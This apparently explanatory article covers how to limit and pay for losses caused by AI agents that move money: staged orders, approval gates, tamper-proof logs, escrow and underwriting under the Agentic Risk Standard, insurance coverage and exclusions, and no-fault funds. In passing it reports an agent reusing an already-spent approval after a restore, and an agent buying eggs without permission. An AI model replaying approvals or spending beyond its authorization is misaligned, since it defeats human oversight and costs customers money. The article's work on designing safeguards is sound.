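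Placing an order in stages limits the loss from a basic mistake, such as buying shares in the wrong company. An agent with $20,000 to invest could buy $1,000 of shares and have separate software check the company, the account and the amount before it buys the rest. These checks won't catch a poor investment idea, since the shares would still match the order.

#### Asking for approval

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) recommends classifying actions by whether compensation is possible and requiring explicit authorization for those where it isn't. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the proposed system can pause it, reduce the agent's permissions, change the details of the request or postpone it.

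Requiring approval only for irreversible or expensive actions makes sense because people who have to approve every balance check will soon stop reading the requests. This would also have suited the retail tasks in POLAR's tests, where a customer can say they want to return a pair of shoes and the agent can proceed even though it cannot undo the return.

The approval screen should show what the customer could get back. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that labels each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows which steps it can restore and which effects will remain. In a study of 37 people, participants felt more in control of recovery with this interface than with a chat window. Both interfaces replayed the same agent actions, so the study measured how people felt about recovery, not how much they recovered.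 For a share purchase, the screen might show that the agent can sell the shares, but the customer would bear any fall in price and $4 in fees.

The system that accepts an approval must record that the agent has used it. In two trials, Zheng and colleagues found that a restored agent could reuse an approval if the server checked only that it was genuine. When the server also kept a list of used approvals, it rejected the second attempt.

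#### Weighing delay against missed prices

Every hold or approval takes time, and prices can move while the agent waits. A simple way to decide is to compare two averages:

saving from the hold = chance of catching a mistake × loss avoided

cost of the hold = average cost of acting later

Suppose an operator holds each $20,000 supplier payment for a day. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and someone catches the error during the hold, the hold saves an average of $20 per payment. A day's interest on $20,000 at 4% is about $2.20, so the hold is worthwhile, provided it doesn't make the payment late.

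Holding a transaction for an hour can cost customers far more than it saves, such as when an agent is selling $20,000 of shares to limit a loss in a falling market. The delay might cost an average of 0.5%, or $100 per sale. If one sale in 1,000 is wrong and reversing it would cost $1,000, the hold saves an average of only $1 per sale.

Ordinary investments fall between these cases. If the agent buys $1,000 of shares and the price rises 1% before it buys the other $19,000 worth, those remaining shares cost $190 more. But the price is about as likely to fall, so for someone investing for years, the average cost of a ten-minute delay is close to zero. An agent trading on news loses more by waiting, because other traders are moving the price in the same direction.

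It therefore makes sense to hold large withdrawals and payments to new recipients, make long-term investments in stages, and let the agent make protective sales immediately, up to a cap. The mandate should state these delays. If a customer has agreed to a one-day hold and the price rises during it, the missed gain results from those terms. A careful agent would have waited too, so the counterfactual measure would not include that gain.

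### Keeping records that show what should have happened

The log needed to undo an action is smaller than the log needed to calculate a loss. To reverse a purchase of 100 shares, software needs only the name of the company, the number of shares and the account. If the customer had asked for an index fund, repair also requires the fund's price at the time and the amount the agent should have invested. Besides the usual logs of instructions, messages, memory, prices and balances, the operator should save:

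- any comparison fund agreed in the mandate
- the versions of the model and its tools
- the request identifier, every attempt and the bank's or broker's response
- any hold, approval or cancellation, with the time
- the compensating action, its price and its fees

With these records, someone can value the intended trade or rerun the agent from the same starting point. The operator should save them as the agent works, in storage that neither the agent nor a rollback can change. Otherwise, a rollback that restores the account could erase the evidence of what the customer lost.

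The compensating action needs an entry separate from the original trade's. If software replaces the purchase at $50 and the sale at $48 with a single note that the position is closed, the record won't show the $200 loss.

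## Setting money aside for losses that cannot be undone

A customer can still lose money after software undoes an agent's action, for example if the software sells mistakenly bought shares for less than they cost. If the agent sends $5,000 to a stranger who disappears, the customer loses the whole sum. Only money can cover these losses. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* explains that an AI system cannot own property or owe a debt under US law, so a person or company has to pay.

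An operator's promise to refund losses is worth only as much as the operator can pay. Suppose a small operator with $200,000 promises to refund every loss caused by its agent's mistakes, and a bad update costs its customers $1 million. They will get 20 cents on the dollar, or less if the operator has other debts. If an anonymous developer released the agent, customers may not know whom to ask for a refund.

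An operator can keep a reserve to repay customers. Suppose it runs 10,000 agents, and in an average year one in 1,000 loses a customer $2,000. That makes ten losses, or $20,000. If the losses are unrelated, more than 20 will occur in only about one year in 600, so a $40,000 reserve is nearly always enough. But a fault that made every agent lose $2,000 on the same day would cost $20 million. The operator also needs to hold the reserve in trust for its customers, because otherwise they may have to share it with other creditors if the operator goes bankrupt.

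### How often anyone pays compensation

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 AI incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. They found compensation in 65 incidents (6.13%), and AI companies paid it in 53 of these. Those responsible made public statements more often, in 541 incidents.

The incidents behind the 6% figure cover every kind of AI harm, including deepfakes and police use of facial recognition, where a refund would often make no sense, so the figure doesn't measure a customer's chance of getting money back after an agent's mistake. The incidents also predate December 2024, so they don't cover the agent accounts that brokers opened in 2026. News reports rarely mention private settlements, and they don't cover shops that quietly refund a customer.

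The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to label most of the incidents. It correctly labeled 87% of the actions in a sample that people had also labeled. The outcome is so rare that ten wrong labels could change the count by 15%. The finding that compensation usually depended on a company's discretion or on legal negotiation is more useful, and it is a good reason to settle who will pay before anything goes wrong.

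### The Agentic Risk Standard

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a way to set money aside for single transactions. Their Agentic Risk Standard, published in April 2026, sets rules for holding and releasing money while an agent does a job. It keeps the agent's fee separate from the customer's capital. When an agent makes a slide deck, only the fee is at risk, so it is enough to hold the fee in escrow until someone has checked the work. But an agent that exchanges currency needs the customer's money before there is any result to check.

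In the paper's example, a customer named Andy wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars.

1. Agreement. Andy's assistant, which is also an AI agent, offers a fee of $0.50. The agent that will make the exchange asks for $2, and the assistant accepts. Both sign a text that states the task, the deadline, the fee and the test for success. Every later message carries a code computed from that text, so neither side can switch to a different version.
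2. Fee. The assistant puts the $2 in escrow.
3. Underwriting. The exchange agent asks for the $10. An underwriter, a company that takes on risk for a price, offers to cover the $10 for a premium of $0.20. It also requires the exchange agent to put up $1 of collateral, which the agent can lose if it fails.
4. Release. Andy pays the premium and the exchange agent locks up its $1. The assistant must then approve the release of the $10, along with either Andy or the underwriter.
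5. Evidence. The exchange agent converts the money and submits the bank's receipt.
6. Evaluation. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the exchange succeeded, the agent gets its fee and collateral back. If it failed, the fee returns to Andy.
7. Claim. If Andy has lost money, he states the amount and the cause and attaches the evidence. The underwriter pays the claim up to the limit of the cover.

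If the exchange agent refuses to post collateral, Andy can cancel the job or go ahead without cover. If he has cover and the agent loses all $10, the collateral covers the first dollar and the underwriter pays the other nine. A $0.20 premium is therefore enough only if such exchanges fail no more than about 2.2% of the time.

The standard works with Google's signed mandates, which can show what Andy authorized before any of his money moves. But it doesn't completely solve the problem of weak promises, because it lets the underwriter choose whether to lock up money for claims in advance. If the underwriter doesn't, Andy relies on the underwriter's solvency instead of the operator's.

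#### The simulation

Hua and colleagues tested the rules on 5,000 simulated transactions. The typical transaction was about $55, though a few were far larger. On average 15% failed, and a failure lost the customer's entire capital. Riskier agents had to post more collateral, and the underwriter set its price as follows:

premium = chance of failure × (amount − collateral) × (1 + loading)

The loading pays for the underwriter's costs and profit. On a $100 transaction with a 15% chance of failure and $50 of collateral, the premium is $7.50 with no loading and $9 with a loading of 0.2. A customer facing an expected loss of $15 would buy cover at either price.

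As the loading rose from 0 to 1, the share of transactions whose customers chose cover fell from 44.6% to 12.6%, and the reduction in customers' losses shrank from 61% to 24%. The underwriter finished with a deficit of 1,412 with no loading and a surplus of 3,419 with a loading of 0.1. Hua and colleagues conclude that an underwriter needs a loading to survive. However, under their formulas an underwriter breaks even on average without one, so the deficit was bad luck in a single run. It is better evidence that an underwriter needs reserves to get through such runs.

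Misjudging risk did much more damage. When the underwriter rated every transaction as riskless, the formula set every premium at zero. Customers chose cover for 82% of transactions, and the underwriter ended with a deficit of 67,483.

Collateral also involved a trade-off. Agents refused to post it more often when the requirement was higher, and half of the customers whose agents refused then cancelled. In the tests of different loadings, these cancellations prevented roughly 12% to 23% of failures, but they must also have prevented transactions that would have gone well. A reliable new operator with little cash could lose business this way.

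The researchers chose the inputs to test the mechanism, so the results don't predict real failure rates or prices. The loss figures also leave out the premiums that customers paid, so the 61% reduction overstates the benefit to them. Two authors work for t54.ai, the startup that publishes the standard's code, and another works for Virtuals ACP, which has its own system for transactions between agents. Both firms could profit if the standard became popular.

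### What counts as the loss

Under the standard, the underwriter pays the claimed loss or the coverage limit, whichever is smaller. Hua and colleagues deliberately left open how to calculate the loss, because the right method depends on the task. In a statement to Lichtenberg (2026) for *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, t54.ai founder Chandler Fang called the paper a "first step" and expects detailed risk models to follow.

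Suppose a customer tells an agent to exchange US$10,000 when a US dollar buys C$1.40. The customer should receive C$14,000, but the agent sends the money to the wrong account. When the underwriter pays the claim, a US dollar buys only C$1.35.

| Definition of loss | Claim | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal: the sum that left the account | $10,000 | C$13,500 |
| Counterfactual: the cost of reaching the position the customer should be in | $10,370 | C$14,000 |

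If the coverage limit is also $10,000, the customer gets $10,000 under either definition, so a promise to cover the counterfactual loss needs a limit above the sum at risk. The nominal claim can also be larger than the counterfactual one. If a US dollar bought C$1.45 at the time of payment, C$14,000 would cost $9,655.

The definitions differ even more when the agent does the job badly. If it makes the exchange a day late at C$1.37, the customer gets C$13,700. No money is missing, so the nominal loss is zero, but the customer is C$300 worse off than if the agent had met the deadline.

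Underwriters have good reason to prefer the nominal definition, because with it they know the maximum loss before the job starts. A counterfactual claim for a token that triples in price could be several times the original sum. A coverage limit caps such claims, so the agreement can use the counterfactual measure if it also names the limit, the price source and the valuation date.

### What insurance pays for

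Insurance usually covers a business for a year rather than a single transaction. The main types differ in what triggers a payment and how they set its amount.

| Type of cover | When it pays | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and cyber insurance | A criminal deceives the business or breaks into its systems | Often the direct financial loss |
| AI liability insurance | The operator is legally responsible for an AI failure | What the operator owes, up to a limit |
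| Performance guarantee | The AI misses an agreed target | Compensation defined beforehand |
| No-fault fund | The loss belongs to a listed category | An amount from a schedule |

Older policies often fail to cover an agent's own mistake. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* explains that such a mistake does not usually trigger cyber insurance, because there was no cyberattack or data breach. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund, which insures lawyers, covers "direct financial loss" from fraudulent instructions and transfers. That wording fits the money that left the account but would be hard to apply to a missed rise in price. Coverage can be uncertain even when a criminal is involved. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* advises buyers to check whether AI output counts as an "instruction" in a crime policy.

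Some insurers are excluding AI altogether. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association, reproduces an exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI, including promises "allegedly made by a chatbot". A company with that clause in its policy would have to pay a claim like Jake Moffatt's against Air Canada from its own funds.

The model clause in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) is narrower and removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI. Another of the office's forms removes cover for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. A bad trade normally causes none of these harms, so the policies those forms amend would probably not have paid for it anyway.

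#### Policies written for AI

Armilla, which sells AI insurance through the Lloyd's market, covers legal costs and liabilities when an AI system underperforms or makes serious errors. A version developed with the insurer Chaucer specifically covers AI agents' actions when no cyber event has occurred. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Armilla raised its maximum cover to $25 million in January 2026 and that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million.

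Liability insurance normally pays what the operator legally owes, so the payout depends on the standard the court or contract uses. If a court awards a customer a counterfactual loss of $6,000, the insurer pays that, minus any part the operator agreed to bear. But if the operator's terms validly cap its liability at $240 in fees, the insurer owes no more than $240. An operator can therefore advertise $25 million of insurance that would pay its customers almost nothing. Insurers also have an interest in terms that limit the operator's liability. Hopkins suggests asking applicants whether their contracts exclude consequential losses, which can include missed profits.

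Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a performance guarantee, which backs an AI supplier's promise with "clear, well-defined" compensation for errors. The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses* reports that the insurer Mosaic offers up to €15 million in cover through the same program, and that defined failures trigger the cover automatically.

Suppose a supplier promises that its agent will mishandle no more than 1% of invoices and offers $100 for each error beyond that. If the agent mishandles 150 out of 10,000, the supplier pays $5,000, whether the errors cost the customer $500 or $50,000. The customer gets paid quickly and doesn't have to prove a loss, but the payment may be much larger or smaller than the actual loss.

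#### When one fault causes many claims

Insurers are especially wary of faults that hit many customers at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies supply more than 80% of the AI models that businesses use. They suggest excluding losses caused by failures in those models for now, since one defect could produce claims from thousands of businesses. That exclusion would remove cover for the kind of loss that an operator's own reserve can't absorb. It could also cause disputes over every large claim, because without good logs it is often impossible to tell a model's error from an operator's setup mistake.

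An insurer's payout also depends on how the policy counts losses. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 million per loss after the operator has covered the first $10,000, and a fault costs 200 customers $5,000 each. The insurer pays nothing if these count as 200 losses, because each is below $10,000, but it pays $990,000 if they count as one loss of $1 million. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should state which errors count as one loss.

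Buyers can't easily compare these details. Leung and colleagues checked 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a public position on only 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of those positions, 52.7% were claims of cover. They treat that share as an upper limit because they relied mostly on insurers' public statements, and the contracts are generally not public. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that it took a decade of claims to settle what the first cyber policies meant, and AI wording is only in its second year.

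### No-fault compensation funds

A no-fault fund could help customers whose operator is insolvent or unknown. The customer would have to prove the loss and show that the fund covers it, but wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, discusses two American examples. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has paid out more than $4 billion in industry money since the 1980s. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays when those responsible can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from them.

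Haykel suggests a pilot fund for AI financial agents that would cover unauthorized transactions above a minimum size. The minimum would probably exclude cases like one from February 2025, when OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. That seems sensible, since investigating such a small claim could cost more than the amount lost.

The fund would need a schedule of payments and a standard for setting the amounts. Refunding the nominal amount lost would be easiest to administer, because staff could check it against a bank statement. Customers whose losses exceed the refund should then keep the right to sue for the rest. Some American states do something similar with no-fault car insurance, letting people sue over severe injuries.

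A shared fund is harder to finance if operators can choose whether to join. Suppose five careful operators each cause $10,000 of losses a year and five careless ones each cause $90,000. If all ten contributed equally, each would pay $50,000. The careful operators would leave, and the others would have to pay $90,000 each. Compulsory membership would prevent this, but careful operators would then subsidize careless ones unless contributions depended on risk.

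### Whether cover makes operators careless

Haykel also warns that companies may spend less on safety if a fund pays for the harm they cause, a problem economists call moral hazard. Haykel doesn't measure the effect, but an example shows how it could arise. Suppose an operator could spend $30,000 a year on checks that would prevent $50,000 of losses. The checks are worthwhile if the operator pays for its own losses, but they save it nothing if an insurer covers every loss at a fixed premium.

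The insurer can restore the incentive by charging careful operators less and making them bear part of each loss. If the operator bears 20% of losses, the checks save it $10,000. A $25,000 premium cut would raise the saving to $35,000, which is more than the checks cost.

AIUC argues that insurance can align companies' incentives and evolve with the technology (Fortune, 2025). Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask how much an agent can do without human approval and whether the operator can show that it can roll back changes. ElevenLabs' AI voice agents went through 5,835 technical tests before the company got insurance linked to AIUC's safety standard. AIUC benefits from the argument for insurance because it sells insurance and maintains the standard. Trout and two of those colleagues work there.

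Lower premiums will reward care only if the tests predict losses. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li explains that thin records and unpredictable behavior make insurance for agents hard to price. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to solve this problem by turning records of agents' behavior into loss estimates for insurers. Even a good test can become outdated when the operator changes the model.

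There is some historical support for the insurers' position. In 1894, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. In 1996, the organization introduced a standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, and a requirement for the device was added to the national electrical code in 1999. According to Trout and colleagues, home fires involving electrical failures fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Other improvements in wiring and buildings may have contributed, and the code probably did more than insurance discounts to get the devices into homes.

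The moral hazard objection is strongest against an operator that would otherwise pay for all its mistakes. Many operators wouldn't, because their terms put the losses on customers or because they would go bankrupt first. For them, having to buy cover or post collateral makes carelessness more expensive than it is now. With collateral, the operator loses its own money when its agent fails, even if the underwriter has misjudged the risk. But $1 of collateral on a $10 transaction is a weak incentive, so the underwriter should also require a spending cap, which would limit the loss if the customer gives the agent too much freedom, knowing that somebody else will pay.
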